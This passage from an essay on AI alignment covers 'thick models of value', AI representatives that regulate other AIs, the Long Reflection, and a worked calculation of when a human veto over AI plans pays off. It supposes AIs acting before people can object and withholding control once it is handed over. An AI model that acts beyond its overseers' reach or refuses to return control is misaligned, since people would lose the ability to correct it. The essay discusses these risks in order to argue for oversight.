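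*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends this work from chatbots to companies, markets and governments. A person wants meaningful connection, but her social network measures how long she scrolls, its owners count daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Even a perfectly reliable oracle wouldn't help her much if the company only asked it which design was better for revenue. Edelman and colleagues want institutions to use "thick models of value", which record what people care about and why, and distinguish these values from habits, addictions and slogans. For example, an AI could negotiate on behalf of thousands of customers and pay a company according to how much their lives improved.

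They also want AI representatives that could use a moral graph of their constituents' values to regulate other AIs faster than people can vote. The representatives would have to give reasons that people could inspect. But if they act before anyone has time to object, they are extrapolating people's wishes much as Yudkowsky's machine would, though less far. Edelman and colleagues describe research on thick models as "still mostly theoretical", so nobody knows yet how well such representatives would work.

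### Thinking before it is too late

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), proposed a "Long Reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future is best. Until then, it would avoid changes it couldn't undo. William MacAskill supports a similar idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), because one group could use advanced AI to lock in its values for an extremely long time.

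Bentham's Bulldog thinks human control can be as irreversible as AI control, because people have locked in bad institutions for centuries. This is true of particular institutions, but people who keep control can still hand it over later, and once they do, they can get it back only if the AIs let them. He suggests a legal process for taking power back if the handover comes early, but it would work only as long as the AIs obeyed it.

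He also compares a human veto over wise AIs to letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. Whether a veto helps depends on how much harm the bad plans would do. Suppose 1% of the AIs' plans are bad, and people would block 70% of the bad plans but also 30% of the good ones. Suppose also that blocking a good plan does 1 unit of harm. If carrying out a bad plan does 10 units, the average harm per plan is 0.1 without a veto and about 0.33 with one, so people should not use a veto. If a bad plan would do 1,000 units of harm because nobody could undo it, the average is 10 without a veto and about 3.3 with one. So even a beginner's veto can be worth having if people save it for irreversible decisions.

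The benefit depends on people noticing bad plans more often than they block good ones, and on delay doing little harm. Waiting until next century to settle a distant galaxy would do little harm, but delay is very harmful for animals in pain, and for digital minds if people are already mistreating them.

A long reflection would also need protection from people who refused to wait. The economist Robin Hanson objects that this protection would require a world government powerful enough to stop anyone from changing things too much, and that such a government might never give up its power. MacAskill recognizes a related paradox, that a society may have to lock in some institutions to keep its values open to change. Free speech and the right to leave would be good ones to lock in, because they help people discover when other rules are wrong.

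An oracle could shorten the wait by saying which choices people could undo and whether another century of debate would be better than deciding now. In many cases, people could act before they finished reflecting. The lawyer's country, for example, could close its fish farms for ten years, pay the farmers, and vote again once people were used to eating something else.
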